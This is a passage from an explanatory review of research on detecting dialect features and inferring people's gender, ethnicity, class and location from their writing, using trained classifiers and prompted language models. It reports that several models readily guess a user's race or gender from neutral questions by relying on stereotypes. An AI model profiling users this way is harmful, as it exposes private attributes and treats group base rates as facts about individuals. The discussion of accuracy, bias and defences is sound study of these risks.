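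Software proposed the near misses by replacing three-word sequences in a positive example with similar ones that were common in the recordings. A researcher then spent 30 to 60 seconds per original sentence choosing three negative and two more positive examples. In a talk on the method, Masis and colleagues contrast "I be out at my bus stop every day" with "I'll be out" and "I would be out", where "be" is standard. All three contain "be", so searching for that word cannot separate them.

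The team hand-checked the 100 utterances each detector ranked highest for each AAE feature. In the interviews, 58% of these utterances contained the feature when the detector was trained on standard rewrites, and 67% when it was trained on near misses. For Indian English, the best combination of both kinds of example reached only 36%.

Such a detector can still be useful for comparing groups if it errs about equally often on each, since some errors cancel out over thousands of sentences. Masis and colleagues ran theirs on all 152,069 utterances and reproduced several findings from hand counts, such as the ranking of Princeville, Washington and Rochester by use of AAE features. They also checked an earlier finding that men used slightly more AAE features than women. It held in the full collection of interviews, and with all 17 features, but not in the features and recordings the original researcher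 used. The team suggest that small samples can distort such results.

### Prompted language models

A large language model needs no special training to detect a dialect feature. A researcher describes the feature in plain words and asks the model whether a passage contains it. In 2025, Porwal and colleagues found that small models were worse at this than older tools. For the habitual "be", OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.67, or 0.74 when the prompt included some labelled examples. A purpose-built classifier reached 0.92, although most of the habitual sentences in its test were artificial.

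Many of the errors were false alarms. One model marked "Because he ain't been back to finish yet" as multiple negation, though it contains only one negative word. The team noticed that models often marked a sentence as having an AAE feature when it contained some other nonstandard form, but thought the evidence too thin to be sure. They also measured the effect of informality and found that, when the prompt included examples, GPT-4o mini was more likely to mark an AAE feature in sentences that rambled or had odd punctuation. A detector with this fault would mark AAE features in an accurate transcript of almost anyone's casual speech.

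In a more demanding test published in 2026, De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 five-turn segments from recorded conversations between AAE speakers and African American interviewers who knew them well, since people may use more standard English with a stranger. A linguist marked five features in the segments: habitual "be", missing "is" or "are", missing -s ("when he come down here"), "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing") and multiple negation. The researchers asked each model about one feature at a time, repeated each question five times and took the majority answer.

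They first used a fixed prompt, which produced many false alarms. Then they told each model about this problem and had it write its own prompt. The table gives the results with the self-written prompts, averaged over the five features. The trained detector, which Masis and colleagues built in 2022, needs no prompt.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
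| Trained detector from 2022 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Turning on reasoning, which makes Google's Gemini model generate intermediate steps before it answers, by itself raised the model's F1 by about 0.22. Without reasoning, the language models given the fixed prompt did worst on the missing -s, where nearly four in five of their positive answers were wrong. The models had to quote the words behind each positive answer, and only about 4% of the false positives quoted words that did not match the transcript. In the rest, a model had misjudged real speech. For example, one labelled "we was" as missing a form of "be", although "was" is a form of "be".

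Gemini, the best detector, still had trouble with omitted words. With reasoning and its own prompt, it found all 30 segments with a missing "is" or "are", but about a third of its positive answers for this feature were wrong. It had no false positives for the habitual "be", a word that is present in the text.

The test is small, with 11 to 30 positive segments per feature, and one linguist labelled it without an AAE speaker to check the labels. But the gap between 0.91 and 0.73 is too wide to be chance, as the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Some of the gap may come from context, because the language models received all five turns while the older detector scored one sentence at a time. However, the older detector was trained on data from the same collection of interviews, which may have helped it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini are smaller versions of their companies' main models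 and date from April 2025, so prompted models can probably score higher than 0.91.

### Dialect density

Once software can detect single features, it can add them up. For example, a speaker of AAE might have 12 places to say or omit "is" in a 200-word passage and omit it in 3, a feature rate of 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If the speaker also uses the habitual "be" once, the passage has four dialect features. Its dialect density is then 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02, or one feature per 50 words.

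Density is easier to compute than a feature rate, but it varies more with the topic. For example, an AAE speaker's density of omitted "is" and "are" drops when they tell a story about last year, because most sentences then need "was", which AAE speakers do not normally omit.

Demszky and colleagues computed density by adding up their detectors' probabilities rather than counting yes-or-no answers. If a detector gives three sentences probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the total is two features. Small probabilities from many detectors also add up, so even a passage with no dialect features gets a density above zero.

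A single density for a long recording can be misleading because speakers use more or less dialect depending on their company, as *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022) points out. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that in tweets from Southern California, the average density of a neighbourhood's tweets correlated at 0.68 with the share of its residents who were African American. As with the French tweets, this is a correlation between averages and does not show how well density would identify one person's ethnicity. The researchers call their measure an approximation of the dialect, not a measure of identity.

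### A perfect classifier that did not measure dialect

Demszky and colleagues also trained BERT to label whole transcripts "Indian" or "US" without first detecting dialect features, so it could use any difference between the two groups. They compared this document classifier with density scores from three kinds of feature detector on two tasks.

One task was to tell Indian transcripts from American ones. The other was to rank the Indian transcripts by how dense they were in dialect features. Lange's hand-marked features provided the correct ranking. The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

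| Source of the score | Accuracy, Indian or US | Rank correlation with expert density |
|---|---|---|
| Document classifier | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Detectors trained on labelled utterances | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Detectors trained on minimal pairs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Text patterns | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The document classifier never confused Indian and American transcripts, but its scores were almost unrelated to how much Indian English grammar a transcript contained. The researchers think it probably relied on other information, such as topics and names. The Indian conversations mention Hyderabad, rupees and Diwali, which are enough to identify them without any grammar. The American recordings also came from a separate project, so differences in transcription could have helped too. Training also rewarded the classifier for confident answers, which would push all the Indian transcripts towards the same high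 score and make their ranking close to arbitrary.

The classifier would therefore probably label an American who described a holiday in Hyderabad as Indian, and it might miss an Indian English speaker discussing baseball in Chicago. Its 100% accuracy came largely or wholly from content rather than form. A second test, against the dialect features themselves, was needed to show this.

The simple text patterns ranked the Indian transcripts about as well as the detectors trained on pairs, because they happened to cover the most frequent features and their errors averaged out. They were weakest at telling the countries apart, because Americans also say "only" and "is there".

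### Testing software and profiling people

Demszky and colleagues meant their detectors for both linguists who study dialects and developers who test software for unfairness. Minimal pairs are useful for such tests even without a detector. The two sentences in a pair mean the same and differ only in a dialect feature, so if a program treats them differently, that feature is the reason.

Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, ran the Indian English pairs through a widely used program that rates how positive or negative a sentence is. The ratings changed when a dialect feature was present. The phrasing "my father, he works for a solar company" made the rating more positive, while the "only" in "I was there yesterday only" made it more negative. The changes had no consistent direction across features, and the set has only 266 sentences. The test therefore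 showed that the program was sensitive to dialect, but not that it systematically penalised Indian English.

Detectors allow much larger tests. De Timmerman and colleagues had their language models write 15,000 continuations of the AAE conversations and used the 2022 detector to look for the five features. It found at least one in 5% to 7.5% of the continuations, depending on the model, compared with 14% of the turns that people actually spoke next, though the human figure is based on only 100 turns. A low figure is not in itself unfair. They cite a study in which AAE speakers rated text chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used.

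A detector that ranks transcripts by dialect density to find hard cases for fairness testing can rank job applicants' cover letters in the same way. Demszky and colleagues call this a dual-use risk because some dialects correlate with ethnicity or country of origin, and Porwal and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for AAE. Masis and colleagues add that their results show a correlation between language and social factors but do not support any claim about how accurate or ethical it is to predict those factors from feature counts.

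Demszky and colleagues also describe a harm that can occur without anyone intending to profile people. A developer might add dialect features to a model that predicts something else, and the model might appear more accurate. Suppose a lender adds dialect density to a model that predicts loan repayment. Density is higher on average among people of lower socioeconomic status, so the model's measured accuracy may well rise. This would happen because the model gives lower scores to applicants who speak the dialect, including those who earn a good income and have never missed a payment.

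## Predicting attributes with classifiers trained on labelled text

Software can learn which words go with which group from a large set of texts whose authors' gender, ethnicity or class the researchers already know. It can then guess these attributes for other people without detecting dialect features. Most author profiling works this way, as did the classifier that distinguished Indian transcripts from American ones. Like that classifier, it can rely on topic instead of form.

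### Adding up the evidence from words

Researchers collect texts and a label for each author. They count how often each group uses each word, and sometimes each sequence of words or grammatical construction. The software learns a weight for every item from these counts. It guesses a new author's label by adding up the weights of the items in that author's text.

Suppose a classifier for gender knows only three words. The rates in this table are invented.

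| Word | Women's uses per 10,000 words | Men's uses per 10,000 words | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 8 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| thanks | 20 | 10 | 2 | +1 |
| team | 4 | 8 | ½ | −1 |

A word's ratio is the rate at which women use it divided by the rate at which men use it. Each use of the word multiplies the odds that the writer is a woman by that ratio. The word's weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which is the number of doublings, so a ratio of 4 becomes +2 and a ratio of ½ becomes −1. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and the total is called the log-odds.

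Suppose someone writes a message containing "lovely" once, "thanks" once and "team" twice. The scores add up to 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. Each point doubles the odds that the writer is a woman, so the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. This assumes that the website has as many women as men. On a forum with four men for every woman, the odds start at 1 to 4, a score of −2. The total for the same message is then −1, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the writer is a man.

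Simply adding up the weights of the words in a text treats every word as new evidence. A write-up of one football match might use "team" six times. If each use doubles the odds that the writer is a man, even odds become 64 to 1, although the word shows only that the writer watched a match. Logistic regression, which many of these studies use, reduces the problem by choosing all the weights together, so that words that usually occur together, such as "team" and "coach", share the weight.

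Real classifiers do the same kind of sum with thousands of items. Researchers should test them on authors who were not in the training data, because a classifier can otherwise score well by recognising individual people's habits and hobbies.

Most published accuracies for such classifiers date from before 2025. They show what the method could extract from text and where it failed, but they are not an upper limit on what software can do today. Language models can guess these attributes without any labelled examples, and *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on data from a gender-profiling competition.

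### Gender

Gender is by far the most studied attribute. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that predicted personal attributes from online traces. Of these, 241 covered gender, 20 ethnicity or race, and 13 income.

Early work looked at function words such as "the", "of" and "she", because people use them whatever they are writing about. They are a fairly good test of form, but not a perfect one, since anyone writing about a sister will use "she" a lot. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) reports that one study reached about 80% accuracy on the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and another reached 72.1% on short pieces of blog posts.

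Social media gave researchers more text and a wider range of topics. Hinds and Joinson found that accuracies often reached 80% or more. In one study they cite, the word stems that pointed to women included "feel" and "girl", while those that pointed to men were "scor", "team" and "win". The men's stems look like sports talk, so a classifier that relies on them would misjudge a woman who follows football.

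Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of text per person. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes a gender classifier for Reddit, a website made up of thousands of discussion forums. Its training and test data came from 24,954 users who had stated their gender and written more than 30 million comments in total, or roughly 1,200 each. The classifier counted words and word sequences and correctly identified the gender of 89.9% of the users held back for testing. On a second set of users, it misclassified 14.4% of the women and 8.1% of the men. It was more likely to misclassify women who had described themselves as "thinking" rather than "feeling" types in a personality test, which suggests that such classifiers may do worse on people who write unlike their group. Because Reddit sorts its users by interest, the classifier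 probably relied heavily on topic, although the test did not separate topic from form.

### When the training and test texts differ

The most systematic tests of gender profiling came from PAN, a yearly series of competitions in which the organisers release labelled texts and teams submit programs to classify unseen texts. In 2016 the organisers supplied tweets for training but tested the programs on other kinds of writing. Half the writers in each set were women, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table gives the best accuracy any team reached on each kind of text, and the accuracy of the team that won on English blogs.

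| Test texts | Number of authors | Best result | Winner on English blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English blogs | 78 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Spanish blogs | 56 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| Dutch reviews by students | 500 | 61.8% | 50.4% |
| English social media | 348 | 55.8% | 50.3% |

The program that scored highest on English blogs did no better than chance on Dutch reviews and English social media. Its blog score is also uncertain, because each of the 78 bloggers counts for 1.3 percentage points and the highest score among more than 20 programs may be partly luck.

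Results from 2014 suggest that the change of genre does not explain all the low scores. In that year's competition, the training data included the same genres as the test data. The best accuracy on English tweets was 73.4%, slightly below what programs trained on tweets later achieved on blogs. For English social media it was 54.2%, about as bad as in 2016. Blogs seem to have been easy to classify and the social media posts hard, whatever the training data.

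Other competitions give stronger evidence that the results do not transfer. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that models trained and tested on the same genre reached 80% to 85% for English tweets. In a 2019 competition on Dutch, the winning team got only 53% to 58% when the genre changed. These results differ in language as well as genre, but *N-GrAM* (2017) reports a comparison within English. A program trained on the 2016 PAN data scored 75.4% on the 2017 data, and one trained on the 2017 data scored 70% on the 2016 data. Both scores were lower than when the program was trained and tested on a single year's data.

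That drop is more likely to come from differences in the people and subjects each collection covered than from a sudden change in how women and men write. For example, the organisers found the 2016 authors through public LinkedIn profiles, which favours people with professional careers, and judged each author's gender from a name and photograph. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) describes profiling classifiers as generally fitting too closely to the kind of text they were trained on.

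The PAN teams also used a wide mix of clues. Some counted function words, punctuation or parts of speech, which are features of form. One team looked for phrases such as "my wife" and "my girlfriend", which come close to stating the writer's gender. Most teams combined several kinds of clue, and Rangel and colleagues could not attribute the good results to any one kind.

In Russian and Italian, as in French, some verbs and adjectives change with the speaker's gender, whereas in Dutch this is very rare. These clues help only if people write about themselves in sentences that require them and the classifier has learned to use them. Even so, they might be expected to carry over to a new genre better than topic does. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (2019) reports accuracies of 65% to 93% for Russian across four genres, but the results for Italian ranged from 51% on YouTube to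 64% on children's writing.

### Ethnicity

Work on ethnicity often starts from Blodgett and colleagues' 2016 study of tweets, although the study was not designed to label people. The team used census averages for each user to learn which words are associated with which areas.

The model treats every message as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each census category used. It initially weights the mixture towards the census figures for the author's neighbourhood. It then assigns each word in each message to one of the vocabularies, updates the vocabularies to match, and repeats these two steps 300 times. As the vocabularies become more distinct, the words in a tweet can outweigh its location. For example, a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood falls outside the African American vocabulary if its words are typical of other areas.

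Some spellings had far larger ratios than those in the three-word example. "Iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely in the African American vocabulary as in the others, and "sumn", for "something", was 521 times as likely. Because the model had seen only single words, Blodgett and colleagues used grammar as a separate check. They compared tweets by users who relied heavily on the African American vocabulary with tweets by users who relied on the white one. The habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the first group, and "done", as in "I done laughed so hard", was about 9 times as common.

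This is good evidence that the model finds text resembling African American English (AAE), but not evidence about the writers' ethnicity, which nobody had recorded. A white teenager who writes like their mostly Black neighbours would also fall in the first group. The names of the vocabularies are also only loose descriptions. The "Asian" one included words from foreign languages in general, and its share of a user's words correlated at 0.29 with the share of Asian residents in the user's areas. For the other three vocabularies the correlation was at least 0.83.

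For *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) paid participants in online surveys to state their race or ethnicity and give their Twitter name, then downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each. This left 3,937 people in four groups: 3,182 white, 374 African American, 241 Latino and 140 Asian.

They also trained a classifier on Blodgett and colleagues' tweets, labelling users by the vocabulary they mostly used. It had an average ROC-AUC of 0.970 on other users from the same data. On the people who had stated their own ethnicity, it scored 0.729 for African Americans and 0.560 for Asians. It had learned to reproduce the vocabulary labels almost perfectly, but those labels matched people's own answers much less well.

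Training on the survey participants' own tweets worked better. The table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing each group from the rest using different kinds of information.

| Information used | African American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.686 |
| Groups of related words | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.731 | 0.758 |
| Individual words | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
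| All text measures and the user's name | 0.884 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.825 |

The first row is the closest to a test of grammar alone. How often people used pronouns, adverbs and other parts of speech carried some information, but individual words, which mix form with content, carried much more. The words that counted most towards "African American" included the dialect spellings "bout" and "naw", as well as "beyonce" and "trayvon", a reference to Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whose killing in 2012 led to national protests. For Asian users, the strongest signs included words in Asian languages, place names and cricket.

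The classifier was 84.2% accurate when choosing among all four groups, compared with 80.8% for always answering "white". Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar concluded that their models were useful for estimating the make-up of large groups but not good enough for judgements about individuals. In tests with equal amounts of training data, the classifier identified African American users under 26 better than older ones (0.878 against 0.759), and those earning under $40,000 better than those earning more (0.853 against 0.770). This agrees with the older finding that AAE features become rarer as status rises.

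Their study also explains why some earlier results look impressive. Other teams had asked annotators to judge users' race from their profiles. Annotators can label only people whose race seems obvious to them, so the resulting test sets contain mostly easy cases. A classifier trained and tested on one such set had a ROC-AUC of 0.954 for African American users, but only 0.798 on people who had stated their own race.

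### Class

Class gets little attention in this field, even though it was the subject of Labov's department-store study. Hinds and Joinson counted only one study of social class among the 327 studies they reviewed. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) found only 20 papers that dealt with socioeconomic status in the main archive of language-processing research. Most measured it by a single proxy, usually income or education, and one used restaurant prices.

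In *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues (2015) used occupation as a proxy for income. They searched Twitter profiles for job titles and checked the matches by hand, which removed about half the accounts and left 5,191 people. They then assigned each person the average British earnings for that kind of job, so everyone in the group containing barbers and beauticians was given an income of £10,793 a year. The model therefore learned to predict the average pay for a person's occupation rather than that person's actual income.

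The model's predictions correlated with these incomes at 0.633 and were wrong by £9,535 on average, when the average income was about £32,500. A much weaker model from the same study, which used only profile statistics such as the number of followers, made predictions that correlated at just 0.205 and were wrong by £11,460 on average. Using people's tweets thus reduced the average error by less than £2,000.

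The topics people wrote about were the most useful predictors. Users with lower incomes swore more, while those with higher incomes wrote more about politics, charities and corporate matters. Those three topics come close to describing certain jobs. A classifier can easily predict the income of a charity director who tweets about charities, but it has learned little about how charity directors speak.

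In *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information*, Aletras and Chamberlain (2018) took the 4,625 of these users whose accounts were still public and predicted which of nine occupational classes each belonged to. Always guessing the largest class, professionals, would be right 35% of the time. A classifier using the topics of each person's tweets was right 49.6% of the time, one using only the accounts they followed 50.4%, and one using both 52%. Someone who never posts can therefore reveal about as much about their occupation as someone who posts daily. Most errors put people in a neighbouring class, for example classifying managers as professionals.

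Cercas Curry and colleagues note that people who state their jobs on social media tend to have prestigious ones. *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter* (2019) warns that the patterns may not hold for users who don't state theirs.

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, avoided this problem by asking people to place their own class on a ladder from 1 to 10. They surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 messages that these people had sent to AI chatbots. Lower-class users (steps 1 to 3) averaged 27 words per message and upper-class users (8 to 10) averaged 18.4. Lower-class users wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often and chose slightly more concrete words, while upper-class users more typically wrote about travel and inclusivity.

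A simple word-counting classifier trained on these messages had a macro-F1 of 39 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, here the three social classes, so a program cannot do well by ignoring the smaller ones. Always guessing the most common class scored 25, because it scores zero for the other two, and guessing at random in proportion to the size of each class would score about 33. Short messages to a chatbot therefore contain some information about the writer's class, but not much.

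### Single comments on Reddit

Researchers still use simple classifiers, partly to find out how easy it is to infer personal attributes. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) used over a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. An existing language model turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. Logistic regression and decision trees then learned to predict each trait from these numbers, separately for each Reddit community.

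Agarwalla and Sayer report gains in macro-F1 over always guessing the most common category. The average gain was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for whether someone was from the United States, 0.242 for whether someone was under 25, and 0.204 to 0.226 for personality traits. These gains look larger than they are because the baseline is low. In a community with equal numbers of men and women, always answering "man" gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, so a gain of 0.254 brings it to 0.59, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin.

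The results depended heavily on the community. The largest gain, 0.443, came from predicting who was under 25 in a forum about bipolar disorder. The smallest, 0.02, came from predicting a "thinking" personality in a forum for transgender men. Gender was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism. The classifiers did well on most traits in forums about money, perhaps because people there describe their lives. Agarwalla and Sayer give "I'm a single male" as an example of what users write. A classifier can predict gender from such a phrase because the user has stated it, so it is unclear how much of the classifiers' success came from style.

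Other weaknesses make the numbers hard to interpret. The team first searched for promising pairs of trait and community and reported results only for those, so the averages describe the best cases. They also do not report splitting the data by user, so the same person's comments may appear in both the training and test data. Users in this collection often wrote more than a thousand comments each, so the classifiers may partly have recognised individuals by their favourite subjects. The Reddit classifier with 89.9% accuracy kept its training and test users apart, but it used each person's whole history. The 2026 study did not test ethnicity or class.

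### Messages that other people send

People who worry about profiling can control what they write but not what others write to them. In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky tested how much those incoming messages reveal. They selected Twitter users whose profiles indicated their gender, with phrases such as "she/her" or "father to two girls", and who had at least 100 public tweets addressed to them. They then trained one classifier on the tweets these users had received and another on the tweets they had written.

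The classifier that used incoming tweets predicted gender correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the one that used the person's own tweets and 52% for always guessing "man". For age, people's own tweets worked better. The study did not cover ethnicity or class.

Some tweets reveal the recipient's gender through forms of address such as "bro" or "ladies", and others through their subject or tone. Words typical of tweets to men included "coach", "nfl" and "player", while "beautiful", "lovely" and "mom" were more common in tweets to women. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few correspondents and levelled off after about 20. Tweets from frequent correspondents or mutual followers revealed gender somewhat better than tweets from strangers.

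Jurgens and colleagues then simulated a defence in which a user attracts new correspondents whose messages hide the pattern. If the user knew exactly which features the classifier used and chose people to counter them, adding 25% more correspondents was enough to reduce its accuracy on gender to about chance. Without that knowledge, the user could choose people who were writing to someone of the other gender, but had to add 80% more. The simulation also assumed that the newcomers would write to the user in the same way they had written to their previous correspondents.

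## Language models that infer attributes from text, and rewriting text to prevent it

A large language model can try to guess any attribute of a writer, whereas a trained classifier can guess only the attribute in its labels. The language model needs no labels because it learned the links between words and groups in its general training. Anyone can paste in a stranger's posts, ask for the writer's sex, income and home town, and get guesses with reasons.

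*Beyond Memorization*, by Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich, was the first broad test of this ability. GPT-4 beat every earlier system by a wide margin on the competition data. Such data usually covers only one to three attributes, so the team also collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recorded eight attributes wherever they could infer them. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three ranked guesses per attribute, with reasons.

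GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time. One of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income. In an example based on the data, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 guessed that the user was in Melbourne, because drivers there use this unusual manoeuvre.

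These accuracies apply only to people whose attributes a human reader could guess. The team scored only the labels they were fairly sure of. These included a sex for 279 of the 520 users, so the 97.8% leaves out 46% of the profiles. The income figure rests on just 40 labels. The labels are the researchers' inferences, not the users' statements, so the score measures how well GPT-4 agreed with careful readers who saw the same comments. Unlike the models, the readers could also see the names of the forums and use a search engine.

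Language models changed the cost of profiling more than its accuracy. The team estimated that the models were 100 times cheaper than human readers and 240 times faster, which would cut 112 hours of work to about half an hour. Someone with a grudge could always read one person's old comments, but reading those of a whole forum was too expensive.

### Tests since 2025

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 263 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They started with only each user's names and added more information at each step. The table gives the share of correct guesses. They used GPT-4o for the last step because they could not submit images to GPT-5.

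| Information given | Gender | Race or ethnicity (5 groups) | Age (6 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 94% | 69% | 35% |
| Names and profile description | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| The same and one post | 95% | 77% | 51% |
| The same and three posts | 97% | 80% | 52% |
| The same and profile picture | 98% | 85% | 58% |

Always answering "male" would have been right for 56% of these users, and always answering "White" for 34%. GPT-5 did far better than these baselines, but most of its accuracy came from the names. Adding three posts raised accuracy by 3 points for gender and 8 for race. GPT-5 never saw posts without names, so the test did not measure what it could infer from the posts alone.

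The sample also favours easy cases. Annotators judged race mainly from selfies, and the team excluded people whose cues were unclear. This kind of selection inflated accuracy in the older classifier studies. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) uses better labels, which come from a survey in which 1,000 Twitter users described themselves.

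*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set of Reddit histories, with 93,591 comments by 208 people. It took age and sex from the labels users had attached to their own accounts, and removed comments that stated either directly. When GPT-4o received a whole history at once, it got the sex right for 93.8% of users, although seven histories were too long for it to process. The Reddit classifier, trained on thousands of labelled users, had reached 89.9% on a different group from these 208. So on long histories, the language model is perhaps only slightly more accurate than the old method.

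Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model on the same benchmark. SynthPAI is a collection of comments that language-model agents wrote in the roles of invented people. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on it in Khan and colleagues' test, but 70.6% in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted any compatible answer, such as an age range that contained the right age, which probably explains most of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer than GPT-4o, scored 67.5% in Yan and colleagues' test.

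Other systems collect the evidence themselves. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gave models with web access only an account name or a link. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system of GPT-4 agents that profiles Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of its inferences by hand and found 85% to 100% correct, depending on the group of attributes. This measures precision, because they checked only inferences the system had made. In Khan and colleagues' test, AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 long histories.

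### Facts disclosed and ways of writing

Most of the clues in these studies come from what people write about rather than how they write. A mention of the hook turn places a driver in Melbourne however the sentence is spelled. Khan and colleagues traced each of their system's guesses to the posts behind it and found that about 3% of a typical user's posts, on subjects like rent, part-time work and university deadlines, were enough to support a guess. Given only those posts, a model guessed age or sex correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts.

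The system's design partly explains this concentration. The software first turns each post into a list of people, places, jobs and relationships, which discards most of the grammar, so it can use only content as evidence. The concentration is therefore weaker evidence that form matters little than it would be if the system could also use grammar and spelling, which run through all of a person's posts. Even so, the system got the sex right for 88.5% of users, about five points below GPT-4o with the full text, so content was enough for most of them.

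A test with a paraphrasing program also suggests that form carries little of the evidence language models use to infer attributes. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a program called DIPPER on Reddit-style texts. It changed most of the wording, reducing the overlap in word sequences with the original (a measure called BLEU, where 1 means identical) to 0.25, while a rating of how much meaning survived stayed at 0.94. A language model's accuracy in guessing eight attributes fell only from 65.0% on the originals to 61.4% on the paraphrases. For gender, it fell from 89.0% to 85.6%. The test is not conclusive, since a paraphrase may keep some of a writer's habits, and texts composed to illustrate an attribute may contain less natural variation in form than real ones.

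Very few studies of language models keep the content of a text fixed and vary only its form. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) does so for African American English (AAE). Its prompts ask for advice about health, pay and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. GPT-5 nano translated each prompt from standard English into AAE, turning "I have had" into "I done had", and a native speaker reviewed the results. For comparison, other versions kept the standard wording and signalled race with a first name, an earlier conversation or an outright statement.

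Without a cue, the models tended to guess that the user was White. Dialect moved their guesses away from that default more than a first name or an earlier conversation did. Both versions of the request contained the same facts, so the change must come from how it was written. The experiment had no real writers, so it measured what the models associate with African American English, not how often they are right about real people. The effect is probably smaller for many real messages, because a translator told to write in a dialect may use its features more often than a speaker would.

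Form and content may never be completely separable. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls this an open question and cites research in which supposedly topic-neutral measures of style varied with topic. For example, a person who mostly writes about last year's holiday will use more past-tense verbs because of the topic, even though tense is a feature of grammar.

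### Guesses from a single neutral question

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would profile people from questions that say nothing about the person asking. They chose 212 questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and removed any that contained personal details. They asked 18 models to reason about the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, type of location and education, with two possible values for each.

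The right answer to all of these was that the writer's attributes were unknown. The team therefore measured the response rate, the share of questions for which a model named a value, which would ideally be zero. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 had response rates near 100% for almost every attribute, while GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. Size did not explain the differences, since some mid-sized models guessed more than larger ones. The team attribute them mainly to how developers trained the models. Some models were cautious only about the best-known sensitive attributes. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed the writer's level of education for over 95% of questions.

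The models mostly guessed that the writer was male, White, urban, well educated and of high status. Their reasons followed stereotypes. They took questions about software or finance as signs of a man, and questions about care or household planning as signs of a woman. For the cruise question, a model inferred a White writer because White people supposedly take more cruises, and an urban one because cruise terminals are in cities. The models were presenting base rates, or guesses at them, as evidence about one person.

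DAIQ cannot measure accuracy, because the researchers did not know who wrote the questions. The prompt also asked for demographic guesses, which may have encouraged them. To look for signs that models make such guesses during ordinary use, Panda and colleagues compared a model's normal answer to a question with the answers it gave after being told that the user was a man or a woman. In all three models they tested, the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender that the model had guessed.

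The team interpret this as a sign that the guess influences the answer, but the topic could influence both. A question about servers may lead a model to guess "male" and also to write a technical answer. That answer would resemble its answer to a man even if the model had never inferred the user's gender.

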